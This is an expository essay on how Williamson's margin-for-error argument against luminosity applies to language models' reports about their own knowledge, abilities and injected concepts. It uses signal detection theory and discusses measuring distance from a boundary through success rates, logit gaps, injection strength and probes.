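# Margins for error in language models' reports about their own internal states

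## What is a margin for error in self-knowledge?

In philosophy, self-knowledge is a person's knowledge of their own mental states, including what they feel, believe, want and know. Many philosophers have thought it more secure than knowledge of the outside world. On this view, a person may misjudge the temperature of a room but can always tell whether they feel cold in it. A margin for error limits both kinds of knowledge. It is the distance from a boundary, such as the one between feeling cold and not feeling cold, within which even a true judgement is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

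The philosopher Timothy Williamson developed the idea in two articles, *Inexact Knowledge* (1992) and *Cognitive homelessness* (1996), and reworked both for *Knowledge and Its Limits*, a book first published in 2000. In it, Williamson (2002) argued that people have no inner realm in which everything is fully accessible to them. He was writing about humans, but language models also make statements about themselves, such as "I'm not sure" or "I can fix this bug", and those statements too concern conditions with boundaries.

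### Luminosity and the cold morning

Williamson's target is a property he named luminosity. A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds. A person can be in a position to know something without having considered it, as long as nothing stands in the way and they would know if they did what they could to settle the question. Gertler (2008), in *Notes to Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes luminosity from omniscience about one's mind, because luminosity requires only that being in a state suffices for the ability to know it, not for actually knowing it. Luminosity also doesn't require infallibility. People can be wrong about a luminous condition through bad reasoning or wishful thinking, as they can about anything, but they could always correct the mistake. Pain is the usual candidate for a luminous condition, and feeling cold seems about as good.

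Williamson imagines someone who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning they consider whether they feel cold. Their answer starts as a firm yes, picks up qualifications, becomes "it's hard to say", and ends as a firm no. Williamson divides the morning into milliseconds, which makes 21.6 million steps if dawn is at six. The person notices no change in how they feel over any one step.

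Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets the argument out as four claims, which in plain words are these:

- At dawn the person feels cold.
- At noon the person does not feel cold.
- If the person feels cold at a given moment, they know at that moment that they feel cold.
- If the person knows at a given moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold one millisecond later.

The four claims cannot all be true. The person feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity they know it, and by the millisecond claim they still feel cold a millisecond later. Repeating this step 21.6 million times implies that they feel cold at noon, when in fact they feel hot. Their feelings at dawn and noon are given in the story, so either luminosity or the millisecond claim must be false.

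Williamson keeps the millisecond claim because he thinks knowledge requires reliability. Suppose the person feels cold now but will no longer feel cold a millisecond from now. They will then be almost as confident that they feel cold, on almost the same basis, and they will be wrong. Their present confidence is correct, but it is too similar to that mistaken confidence to count as knowledge. Srinivasan gives a more everyday example. Someone looks out of the window and believes, truly, that it is raining, but they are looking at a film of rain on a screen that a prankster has put up outside. They would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped, so they do not know that it is raining.

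If Williamson is right, there is some stretch of the morning in which the person feels cold but is in no position to know it. They cannot tell when they are in it, because knowing "I feel cold and do not know that I do" would require knowing that they feel cold, which would make the second half false.

### The principle in numbers

Stated generally, the margin-for-error principle is that one knows in a case that a condition holds only if the condition also holds in all sufficiently similar cases. Williamson gives a more exact version for conditions that depend on a single quantity v, as "the tree is at most fifty feet high" depends on the tree's height. There is some positive number c for which the following is true of any two cases, α and β:

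> If v(α) and v(β) differ by less than c, the condition must also hold in β for a person in α to be in a position to know that it holds in α.

The simplest application is a condition that holds exactly when a quantity x is at least b. Call the margin m. To know at x that the condition holds, every value closer than m to x must lie at or above b, and that is so only if x − m is at least b. Hence one can know that the condition holds only when

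x ≥ b + m.

If the same margin applies to the opposite judgement, x must be at or below b − m for one to know that the condition does not hold. Between b − m and b + m, one can know neither that it holds nor that it does not.

Srinivasan suggests imagining a feeling that comes in units, with a firm cut-off at 100. The margin here is 5 units, chosen only for illustration.

| Units of cold feeling | Does the person feel cold? | Does the margin leave room for knowing it? |
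|---|---|---|
| 92 | No | Yes |
| 97 | No | No |
| 103 | Yes | No |
| 108 | Yes | Yes |

A person who judges "I feel cold" at 103 is right, but they could easily have made the same judgement at 99, where it would have been wrong. Under the principle, the judgement at 103 is therefore true but isn't knowledge. Whether such failures of knowledge should show up as actual errors is a separate question. A "yes" in the last column means only that the judgement is outside the margin, which is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

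Knowing that one knows requires a further margin. In this simple model, a person can know that they feel cold only at 105 or above, so with the same margin again, they can know that they know it only at 110 or above. At 108, they may know that they feel cold without being in a position to know that they know it. Williamson compares this to a child on a cliff who is safe only if at least three feet from the edge. At four feet the child is safe, but not safely safe, because one short step could leave them unsafe.

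Williamson's fuller argument concerns a Mr Magoo, who looks out of a window at a tree that is 666 inches tall. Mr Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. He also knows that his eyesight is too poor to rule out a height that is only one inch off. Suppose that whenever he knows something relevant, he knows that he knows it. Then he can reason, "I know that the tree is not 0 inches tall. If it were 1 inch tall, I would not know that. So it is not 1 inch tall." By repeating this step, he would come to know that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is false. Williamson accepts the deductions and rejects the supposition. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, thinks the argument is fallacious because a margin describes what someone knows from one inexact perception, not everything they know.

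Any positive margin m, however small, is enough to defeat luminosity, so the argument does not depend on how wide m is. Williamson allows the width to differ between conditions and along the scale of a single condition. When someone judges the heights of trees, for example, the margin is smaller for trees under ten feet. He also doubts that anyone could measure margins accurately, since the word "know" is vague. The width still matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust a report, because they could ignore a margin of a thousandth of a unit but not one of thirty units.

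### Objections to the argument

The reasoning resembles the ancient paradox of the heap and its variant about baldness, in which one hair never makes the difference, so a man with a full head of hair turns out bald. Williamson tests whether the resemblance matters by replacing the vague word with a precise one. If we stipulate a cut-off for "bald", the paradox's key premise is plainly false at that cut-off. If we instead define "feels cold" by some bodily measurement the person has no access to, the millisecond claim stays as plausible as before, because it depends on people's limited ability to tell their sensations apart, not on the vagueness of a word. The table likewise has a strip between 95 and 105 even though its boundary is sharp.

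A harder objection is that reliability alone does not require a margin for error. Reliability ordinarily means not having false beliefs in similar cases, and a person whose belief stopped at the same instant as the feeling would meet that requirement right up to the boundary. Williamson accepts the logical point, and his formal derivation includes the further premise that belief does not track the underlying quantity perfectly. Srinivasan gives an empirical reason for something like this premise. She argues that creatures like us are disposed to believe in one situation what we believe in a very similar one. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So a person at the last moment of feeling cold could easily have gone on believing they were cold a moment too long, even if they did not. On her reconstruction, whether a creature's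 states are luminous depends partly on how that creature works. This version of the argument is the most useful for thinking about machines, since we cannot assume that they share our dispositions.

Some philosophers reply that a feeling may depend partly on one's beliefs about it. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, holds that Williamson's argument succeeds only on the assumption that a condition and one's beliefs about it have no constitutive connection, even after ideal reflection. If feeling cold consisted partly in believing that one feels cold, the feeling and the belief would stop together. Williamson has a second version of the argument for this case, based on confidence. Even if the belief and the feeling end at the same instant, one's confidence that one feels cold is only slightly lower a moment later, when it is misplaced. The dispute is still open. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous,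 Ergo Bright Beliefs*, grants that the margin argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge but denies that it carries over straightforwardly to belief.

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, found another kind of gap, which also bears on language models. The argument for a margin assumes that the quantity could easily have been slightly different. If its value is the same in all the close cases, the argument fails, however inexact the knowledge.

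### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and computes what might come next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a result from a token's vector and information from other tokens, then adds that result to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the numbers the model computes along the way its activations. The weights, which determine what each layer does with its input, come from training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

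At the top of the stack the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities: if token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability spreads. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next token. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different attempts. If a model puts 90% on "Canberra" as its one-word answer to a question about Australia's capital, then in a hundred attempts it will give that answer about ninety times. Its success rate on the question is 0.9.

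A self-report comes out of the same process. When a user asks whether the model knows something, "yes" and "no" are tokens with scores. Suppose they are the only two candidates and T is 1. If "yes" scores 3 points above "no", its probability is about 95%; with a lead of 1 point it is 73%, and with no lead 50%. The reply can therefore change from one attempt to the next while the activations behind it stay the same. If the program always takes the top token instead of sampling, a tiny change in the scores flips the reply when the lead crosses zero. This roughly parallels Williamson's two versions of the cold morning, since the printed word can switch suddenly, as outright belief can, while the probability changes gradually, as confidence does.

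In one sense, models almost automatically satisfy something like Srinivasan's premise about dispositions. Nearly all the arithmetic inside a standard model is continuous, so a small enough change in the activations produces only a small change in the probability of "yes". But that probability could still change steeply. If it went from 1% to 99% over a tiny range of the relevant quantity, at exactly the right place, the margin would be too thin to matter. The architecture therefore makes some margin likely, but its size has to be found by experiment. Neighbouring cases can also be hard to identify, since changing even one word of a question changes the input discontinuously.

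Mahtani's objection applies here too. If a model's weights and settings are fixed, its success rate on one exactly worded question is also fixed and could not easily have been different. Applying the principle therefore requires similar cases from elsewhere, such as rewordings of the question or other questions on which the model does slightly worse, and the philosophical argument does not determine which to use.

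Williamson's theory is about subjects who rely on their beliefs when they reason about what to do, and people disagree over whether language models are such subjects. But we can test whether a model's statement is reliable without settling whether the model believes or knows anything. The test is whether the statement would still have been true in similar cases where the model produces the same statement.

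*Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern, 2018) separates a report from the state it describes, using the example of an imaginary robot that tastes coffee. The robot's sensor gives one reading for 0 to 9 grains of sugar, the next for 10 to 19, and so on, with an error of up to a few grains. Because identical cups can give adjacent readings, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by no more than one. It therefore always reports cups one grain apart as equally sweet, but reports cups with very different amounts of sugar as different. Each report depends on the sugar in the cup, the sensor's reading, and the robot's rule for what to report. A report can be wrong because the reading is noisy or because the rule is badly placed, and only the noise resembles a margin for error. In a language model, the report criterion is the level of internal evidence at which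 the output changes from "no" to "yes", and training might have set it well away from the boundary of the state being reported.

### Three kinds of self-report

When a model says "I know this" about the answer to a question, the underlying quantity is its success rate on that question, and the boundary is whatever rate one takes to count as knowing. Suppose the boundary is 70% and the margin is ten percentage points. If the model gets the question right 74% of the time, "I know this" is true but falls inside the margin. At 85%, it falls outside. "I don't know" is true at 65%, but the model could be in a position to know that only at 60% or below. The report is more like Mr Magoo's second-order judgement than the judgement that one feels cold, because it is about a kind of knowledge.

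"I can do this" is about a task, perhaps one with hundreds of steps, such as repairing a program. The relevant quantity is again the success rate, but the statement is usually a forecast. Sampling will affect how the steps go, and a single bad step may make the attempt fail, so the activations at the time of the forecast need not determine the outcome. Making this forecast is more like judging the height of a distant tree than reporting a present feeling.

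"I notice this concept" is about the model's activations at the time of the report. Researchers can create the condition by adding a vector that represents a known concept to the residual stream, then asking the model whether it notices anything. The quantity is the strength at which they add the vector. If the condition is that someone has added a concept, it holds at any strength above zero, so b is 0 and m is at least the strength below which a "yes" is too unreliable to count as knowledge. This is the closest of the three examples to the cold morning.

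When a model is asked whether a concept has been added to its activations, the wording of the question matters. A question that names the concept is likely to bring a representation of it into the activations, whether or not anyone has added one. Williamson exempts a few odd conditions from his argument for a similar reason. For example, anyone who considers whether they are entertaining the thought that it is raining is thereby entertaining it.

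## What pattern of errors would it produce in a model's reports?

The margin-for-error principle implies only that true judgements close to a boundary are not knowledge. It does not by itself predict any errors, because someone could judge cases close to the boundary without ever being wrong.

Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, describe an agent with a margin and no errors at all. Suppose coldness runs from 0 to 1, the agent feels cold above a boundary b, and the nearby cases are those within a distance w, all equally likely. They define confidence as the chance, across nearby cases, that the agent relies on "I feel cold" when deciding what to do. Their ideally reliable agent relies on it in exactly the nearby cases where it is true. Its confidence at coldness i is therefore the share of nearby cases in which it feels cold. Within w of the boundary, that share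 is

(i + w − b) / 2w,

which is one half at the boundary and reaches 1 at a distance w above it. If knowledge requires confidence above 0.9, the agent can know that it feels cold only when i exceeds b + 0.8w, even though it never relies on a falsehood. This argument doesn't use Williamson's premise about similar confidence in similar cases. It needs only the assumption that knowledge requires high confidence.

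To predict errors, we also need an assumption about how a report can differ from the state it describes, and the natural one is noise.

### A noisy threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar to perception, treats a judgement as the product of noisy internal evidence and a criterion for how much evidence is enough. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales extends it to people's judgements about their own experiences. He starts with the example of a man standing in an alley. A passer-by sees him easily when the lamp is on, but takes his face for a shadow when it is off. But a passer-by who has just heard that a robber is on the run will judge, on the same poor evidence, that someone is there.

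Égré and Bonnay (2010), in *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of clarity*, compared Williamson's account of imprecise knowledge with rival accounts and proposed a logic of degrees of clarity inspired by signal detection theory. The noisy threshold described here is simpler, and it isn't Williamson's.

Let x be the underlying quantity, and let the condition hold whenever x is at least b. A language model's answer depends on an internal reading of x,

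r = x + ε,

where ε is noise that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The language model answers "yes" when r is above its report criterion c. The probability of a "yes" is then

P(yes) = Φ((x − c) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the criterion sits exactly at the boundary, the error rate at a distance d on either side is Φ(−d/σ). That is 50% at the boundary, 31% at half a σ, 16% at 1σ, 2.3% at 2σ and 0.1% at 3σ.

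We can get a margin from this curve by choosing the maximum error rate we will tolerate. An error rate of 5% requires a distance of about 1.6σ, 1% requires about 2.3σ, and 0.1% requires about 3.1σ. Suppose a model counts as knowing an answer if it gets the question right at least 70% of the time, and σ is four percentage points. With a 1% error rate, the margin is a little over nine points, so "I know this" becomes reliable at a success rate of about 79%.

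Williamson's principle requires the condition to hold in all sufficiently similar cases and allows no such tolerance. But a normal curve never reaches zero, so some risk of error remains at any distance. The width of the margin in this construction therefore depends partly on the language model and partly on how much error someone is willing to accept.

A language model's reports can be noisy even though its activations are the same every time for fixed weights and a fixed prompt. Some of the noise comes from sampling. Drawing "yes" or "no" at temperature T is mathematically equivalent to adding a random number with a standard deviation of about 1.8T to the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", then answering "yes" if the result is positive. The rest comes from everything other than x that affects the reading, such as the question's topic or wording, so two questions with the same success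 rate may produce quite different readings. Data collection has to separate these sources, because repeating the same question averages out the sampling noise but not an error due to wording. Finding that error requires rewording the question or asking others with the same x.

The noise is in the reading rather than the state itself, and the reading can get worse while the state stays intact. Morales cites patients with prefrontal cortex damage who did a visual task normally but had lost about half of their efficiency at judging their own performance.

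### A criterion away from the boundary

Suppose training has made a model reluctant to answer "yes", so that its criterion is 2σ above the boundary. The noise is the same as before, but the pattern of errors is very different.

| Value of x | Does the condition hold? | Error rate with c at b | Error rate with c at b + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b − 2σ | No | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
| b − 1σ | No | 16% | 0.1% |
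| b + 1σ | Yes | 16% | 84% |
| b + 2σ | Yes | 2.3% | 50% |
| b + 3σ | Yes | 0.1% | 16% |
| b + 4σ | Yes | under 0.01% | 2.3% |

The reluctant model misses a state 1σ above the boundary 84% of the time, and its miss rate falls to 1% only when the state is about 4.3σ above the boundary. It rarely gives false alarms, wrongly answering "yes" only 2.3% of the time even when the state is immediately below the boundary. Its "yes" is good evidence that the condition holds, but it answers "no" so often when the condition does hold that a "no" is poor evidence of the condition's absence.

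In signal detection theory, sensitivity (usually written d′) is independent of the criterion. Morales says the criterion largely reflects an observer's expectations and goals, including what they stand to gain from each answer. Someone who knows a model's criterion can allow for it or retrain the model to move it. In the example, moving it back to the boundary would cut the misses at b + 1σ from 84% to 16%. But moving the criterion can't remove the overlap that noise creates between states just above the boundary and those just below it.

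The reluctant model's answers vary most at its criterion, b + 2σ, where it says "yes" and "no" equally often. Just above the boundary b, it gives the wrong answer about 98% of the time, and rewording the question will rarely change that answer. An experimenter who looked for self-ignorance only where answers disagree would miss the cases in which the model is most often wrong.

The reluctant model also illustrates the difference between a low error rate and knowledge. At b − 1σ it correctly answers "no" 99.9% of the time. But it would usually also answer "no" at b + 1σ, where that answer is false. If cases 2σ apart count as sufficiently similar, then under Williamson's principle its "no" at b − 1σ isn't knowledge.

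### Other patterns, and how to tell them apart

A model's self-reports might also go wrong for reasons unrelated to boundaries. Some replies may not depend on the internal reading at all, perhaps because the model learned "I'm not sure" as a polite phrase. If one reply in ten is a coin toss, the error rate levels off at 5% or higher as x moves away from the boundary, so no distance satisfies the 1% standard. If no reply depended on the reading and 80% of replies were "yes", the model would be wrong 20% of the time everywhere above the boundary and 80% of the time everywhere below it.

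When the criterion is displaced, errors are rare on one side of the boundary, jump as x crosses it, and decline over several σ on the other side.

Confident errors far from any boundary would be harder to explain by a margin for error. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 5% of the time, yet answers "I know this" with near certainty however the question is worded. If the boundary is at 70% and the noise is a few points, this should almost never happen. The answer more likely depends on something other than the success rate, such as how familiar the topic is. Topic or phrasing would predict such errors better than distance from the boundary would.

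People seem to make mistakes of this kind. Morales points out that they are overconfident about what they can discriminate at the edge of their visual field, where colour vision is poor. He also quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks people make "gross, enduring mistakes" about their current experience, but considers this view too pessimistic. Morales expects accuracy to depend on intensity, so that people misjudge a faint pain, which is much closer to the noisy threshold, more often than a severe one.

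Stated confidence can help separate these patterns. In signal detection theory, an observer is more confident the further the reading is from the criterion. Suppose the criterion is at the boundary, and a model expresses high confidence only when the reading is at least 1.5σ from the criterion. It will make a highly confident mistake 6.7% of the time at the boundary, 0.6% of the time 1σ away from it and 0.02% of the time 2σ away. Most errors near the boundary should therefore come with lower confidence, and highly confident errors should be rare at any distance.

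Numerical confidence can track x perfectly and still be a bad answer to the question. Srinivasan imagines Henry, who watches a glass fill with water and whose confidence that it is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full. When the glass is a fifth full, he is 20% confident that it is at least half full, although anyone can see that it isn't. She uses the case against the suggestion, made in *Luminosity Regained* and elsewhere, that confidence which follows the underlying quantity in this way is as reliable as confidence could be. A language model could make the same mistake. Asked how likely it is that its success rate on a question is at least 70%, it might just estimate the success rate. If it gets the question right 30% of the time, "30%" would be a poor answer even though it estimates the rate well.

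A peak in errors at the boundary is weak evidence for anything specific to self-knowledge, because any noisy classifier has one. An imprecise kitchen scale used to separate parcels above 2 kg from those below will make most of its mistakes on parcels close to 2 kg. A separate program that guessed from a question's text whether a language model would answer it correctly would also do worst near the boundary, even with no access to the model's internal state. Even perfectly accurate reports can appear to have a peak if the experimenter measures x imprecisely, since the experimenter is most likely to misclassify cases near the boundary.

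Error totals can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a test contains 1,000 questions at 2σ from the boundary and 20 questions on it. A noisy threshold would produce about 23 errors on the distant questions and 10 on the boundary questions. The error rate is still more than twenty times as high on the boundary, so the comparison has to use the rate at each distance.

Moving the boundary is a more demanding test. One could ask a model whether it would get a question right at least half the time, and then whether it would do so at least nine times in ten. If its answers follow a noisy reading of its success rate and its criterion adjusts to the question, the peak should move from 50% to 90%. If the same questions get a "yes" both times, the criterion hasn't moved, and a peak at one of the two boundaries would be a coincidence. The width of the peak should also match the σ estimated from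 how much answers vary between rewordings. These predictions could easily turn out false, unlike the prediction that there is a peak.

### Does the argument confuse knowing with reporting?

The noisy threshold describes reports, whereas Williamson's principle is about knowledge. Halpern thinks that modelling the two carefully undermines one of Williamson's premises. He remarks that, "very roughly speaking", Williamson uses "know" where he uses "report", but his objection is more specific and concerns an example in which someone estimates the size of a crowd. Williamson assumes this person knows that if the crowd has exactly n people, they do not know that it does not have exactly n − 1.

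Halpern's coffee-tasting robot is a counterexample. When a cup holds n grains of sugar, the robot's sensor gives a reading between (n − 4)/10 and (n + 4)/10, both rounded down. A cup with 16 grains can therefore give a reading of 1 or 2, but a cup with 15 grains always gives 1. If the robot knows how its sensor works and gets a reading of 2 from a cup with 16 grains, it can rule out 15, even though 15 is right next to the true value. If it gets a reading of 1 from the same cup, it can't rule out 15, so its knowledge depends on the reading as well as the amount of sugar.

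Later work develops the idea. In *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, Dutant follows Halpern in proposing a different margin requirement, which keeps the demand for safety but blocks Williamson's argument. He finds it counterintuitive that no possible creature with inexact knowledge could know that it knows whenever it does. *Margin for error semantics and signal perception* eliminates the margin principle by representing the world and the subject's perceptions separately, and distinguishes "necessary" from "possible" knowledge. Roughly, a robot with 16 grains in its cup possibly but not necessarily knows that there are not 15, because one reading it might get would rule out 15 and another would not.

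The best reply is that the robot can rule out 15 only under assumptions that are doubtful for self-knowledge. Its sensor noise has a hard limit. If the noise were normally distributed, a reading of 2 would make 15 grains less likely but wouldn't exclude it. The robot also has perfect access to its own reading. Halpern acknowledges that his logic assumes perfect introspection, and says that very little of his treatment of vagueness depends on it. That simplification may be harmless when the subject is sugar, but in self-knowledge the reading is itself one of the internal states in question, and we can't assume that the system reports it without error. Halpern mentions that the robot might read a 1 when its sensor shows 2. If it can also read a 2 when the sensor shows 1, an apparent 2 no longer rules out 15.

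A margin also reappears in Halpern's own framework. Suppose an agent estimates people's heights with an error of at most α/2, and calls someone tall only if the estimate rules out their being below the threshold for tallness. The estimate must then be at least α/2 above the threshold. Since the estimate may also be α/2 too low, the agent is certain to call someone tall only if they are at least α above the threshold. Halpern proves that, in this example, this condition is the same as Williamson's condition for being clearly tall, which requires the person to be tall in every case within α. He takes this as a reason to do without Williamson's claims about knowledge.

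Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's reports may need only one point from the theory, that a true "yes" may fail to appear within a strip of width α, whether or not we describe this as a lack of knowledge. The agent in this example never makes a false report. When its estimate is too close to the threshold, it calls the person neither tall nor not tall, so its margin would show up in the data as abstentions.

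### Gradual change and abrupt switches

Williamson's argument depends on gradual change, such as the slow warming after dawn. Srinivasan illustrates this with Henrietta, who watches a glass drain and believes it is at least half empty exactly when it is. Her confidence rises steeply and reaches 80%, her threshold for belief, at the halfway point. Srinivasan thinks Henrietta doesn't yet know at that point that the glass is half empty, because she was 79% confident just before, when it was false. If her confidence had instead jumped from 0% to 80% at the halfway point, she would have known at once, and the condition would be luminous for her. Physical systems rarely jump like this, so Srinivasan doubts that much is luminous for creatures like us.

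A language model might come closer to such a jump than a person does, since its answer can depend very steeply on its activations. But finding a sharp switch inside a model would not show that it has no margin. The noisy threshold also contains a sharp switch, because the answer changes the moment r passes c, but its error curve is smooth because the noise enters before the switch. The same would be true of an internal "gate" that switches on reports of an implanted concept. The pattern of errors would depend on how much noise enters before the gate and where the gate sits. With very little noise and a gate well above the boundary, the model would miss nearly every state between the boundary and the gate, and detect nearly every state above the gate.

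The state being reported might also change abruptly. Suppose x jumps from 3σ below the boundary to 3σ above it, with no values in between. With the criterion at the boundary, the error rate is about 0.1% on both sides, and no case falls within the margin that a 1% standard implies. Even if Williamson's principle is correct, it would disqualify no true reports. An experimenter can accidentally create this situation by injecting a concept into a model's activations either very strongly or not at all. The model might then answer almost perfectly, but the experimenter would need to test intermediate strengths to measure the width of its margin.

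## How is a model's distance from a boundary measured?

To test for a margin, an experimenter compares error rates at different distances from a boundary, which requires a numerical estimate of each case's distance. Besides the success rate and the injection strength, the experimenter can use the model's token probabilities or the output of a probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input), though each of these can be inaccurate for its own reasons.

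### Success rate

The simplest procedure is to ask a model the same question n times and count the correct answers. If k are correct, the estimated success rate is p̂ = k/n. *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses 32 answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.5. It classifies a question as "highly known" at 85% or more, "maybe known" from 30% up to 85%, "weakly known" below 30% but above zero, and "unknown" at zero. Another experimenter could reasonably choose different boundaries, since 85% and 30% are conventions and don't necessarily mark a change in the model.

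The estimate is also rough, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 8 percentage points for a true rate of 70% and 32 answers. A question with a true rate of 80% has a one in five chance of counting as highly known, and a model that correctly denied knowing it that well would then appear to be wrong. Some experimenters avoid this problem by dropping the uncertain questions. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) labels a question known if at least seven sampled answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and filters out the rest. This produces clean training data, but it removes the questions needed to test for a margin.

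Success rates also depend on the temperature. Suppose a one-word answer has two candidates, and at temperature 1 the right one has a 60% probability and the wrong one 40%. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 69%, with the same weights and question.

Repeated samples also hold the wording fixed, and a model may get one wording right every time and another wrong every time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) therefore averages over rewordings:

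ρ = (number of rewordings the model answers correctly) / (number of rewordings).

Rewording the question comes closer to producing the similar cases that Williamson's principle requires. The weakness is that someone has to decide which rewordings keep the question's meaning.

Percentage points are an awkward unit near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 59% raises the odds of success from 1 to about 1.4, while going from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99. Taking the logarithm of the odds allows for this, and the distance from a boundary b becomes

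ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(b / (1 − b)).

With the boundary at 70%, a success rate of 80% is 0.54 above it in log-odds, and a rate of 60% is 0.44 below. In the example with two candidate words, the log-odds of success equal the difference between the two words' scores divided by the temperature, so the unit corresponds to something the model computes. But the log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of both correct and incorrect answers, which gives 4.17 for 32 correct answers out of 32 and 3.04 for 31. That one-answer difference is about twice the distance between 70% and 80%.

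### The gap between the top two answers

Sampling dozens of answers is slow, and a single run already produces probabilities. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists two ways to compare the leading token with the runner-up: the probability gap, p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎, and the logit margin, z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎, where the logits z are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Two cases with the same probability gap can have different logit margins. If a model puts 48% on "Canberra" and 42% on "Sydney", the probability gap is 6 points and the logit margin at temperature 1 is 0.13. If it puts 10% on one word, 4% on the next and divides the rest among many less likely words, the gap is still 6 points but the logit margin is 0.92.

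*MARS* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, argues that probability-based measures overstate confidence when logits are large, and uses the ratio of the top two logits instead. This ratio seems a poor measure of distance, because adding the same number to every logit changes it but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 4 and 2 give the leading token the same odds over the runner-up as logits of 20 and 18, but the ratio of the smaller to the larger is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

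A single token also may not identify the model's answer. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measures confidence from one run, and has to skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" to find the first token with any content. Even that token may be "New", which doesn't show whether the answer will be New York or New Delhi.

For claims of knowledge, though, the main problem is that the gap measures distance from the wrong boundary, the point at which the model would give a different answer. A model that puts 95% probability on "Sydney" as Australia's capital is very far from changing its answer, but it answers correctly at most 5% of the time.

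### Injection strength

When experimenters implant a concept in a model, they set its strength directly. If H is the vector of activations at some point in the model and v is the vector for the concept, the injection replaces H with H + αv, where α is the strength. α has no sampling error. But detecting the injection depends on how much it stands out from the ordinary variation in the activations, which α alone does not determine.

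In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) derive a signal-to-noise ratio that compares the shift caused by an injection with the activations' usual variation. If a single activation varies across similar prompts with a standard deviation of σ, and the injection shifts it by αv, then the shift is αv/σ standard deviations. With thousands of activations, σ becomes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The derivation assumes that the variation follows a normal distribution around a baseline μ.

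Now imagine a detector that multiplies each activation's departure from the baseline by a weight and adds up the results. With weights w, its reading is wᵀ(H − μ). Without an injection, the reading has a mean of 0 and a variance of wᵀΣw. An injection moves the mean by αwᵀv and leaves the variance alone, so the separation in standard deviations is

αwᵀv / √(wᵀΣw).

The weights that make this as large as possible are w = Σ⁻¹v, which count a change for more if it lies in a direction where the activations normally vary little. Substituting them gives αvᵀΣ⁻¹v on top and √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) underneath, so

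SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Suppose two concept vectors both have length 2. The first points in a direction where the activations have a standard deviation of 4, and the second in an independent direction where it is 0.5. At strength α = 1, their signal-to-noise ratios are 0.5 and 4. A detector with its threshold halfway between the injected and uninjected means would be wrong 40% of the time about the first concept and 2.3% of the time about the second. The first would need a strength of 8 to be as many standard deviations from the boundary as the second is at strength 1. Vectors can also differ in length, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa deliberately don't rescale theirs, so the same α can mean a larger change for one concept than for another.

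The ratio is an upper limit for linear detectors because it assumes ideal weights and the right baseline. If a model reads its state with other weights w, the separation is smaller, and it is zero when wᵀv is zero. This may explain why a model that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect one family of vectors missed equally long vectors in unrelated directions.

Estimating Σ is difficult too. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models used, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so Σ has over six million distinct entries. An estimate from fewer than 3,584 prompts has no inverse. The estimate also depends on which prompts count as similar, because activations will vary less across rewordings of one question than across unrelated texts.

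Normal noise is only an approximation, and detection in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's data rises more steeply than the formula implies. Their trained Gemma model detected 0% of injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. They take the sharp rise as confirmation, but a fixed threshold with normal noise that matched the last two figures would also give about 29% detection at strength 0.5 and false alarms on one uninjected run in ten, and they saw no false alarms.

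Researchers can also measure an injection by its effect on the output. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without an intervention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A random vector usually disturbs the output less than a concept vector of the same length, so Ferrara adjusts the random vector's strength to make the two divergences match. They nearly matched in Qwen2.5-7B (0.231 against 0.234), but in Mistral-7B the random vector ended up about 40% too disruptive. Divergence is useful for making controls fair, but it has a drawback as a measure of distance, since a concept could be strongly present in the activations and barely affect the next word.

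### Distance from a probe's dividing plane

For states that nobody has implanted, an experimenter can train a probe. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total wᵀh exceeds a threshold t. The points where the total equals t form a flat surface through the space of activations, and the signed distance of a point h from it is

(wᵀh − t) / ‖w‖,

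where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In two dimensions, with w = (3, 4), t = 10 and h = (6, 3), the total is 30 and the distance is 20/5 = 4 on the "yes" side.

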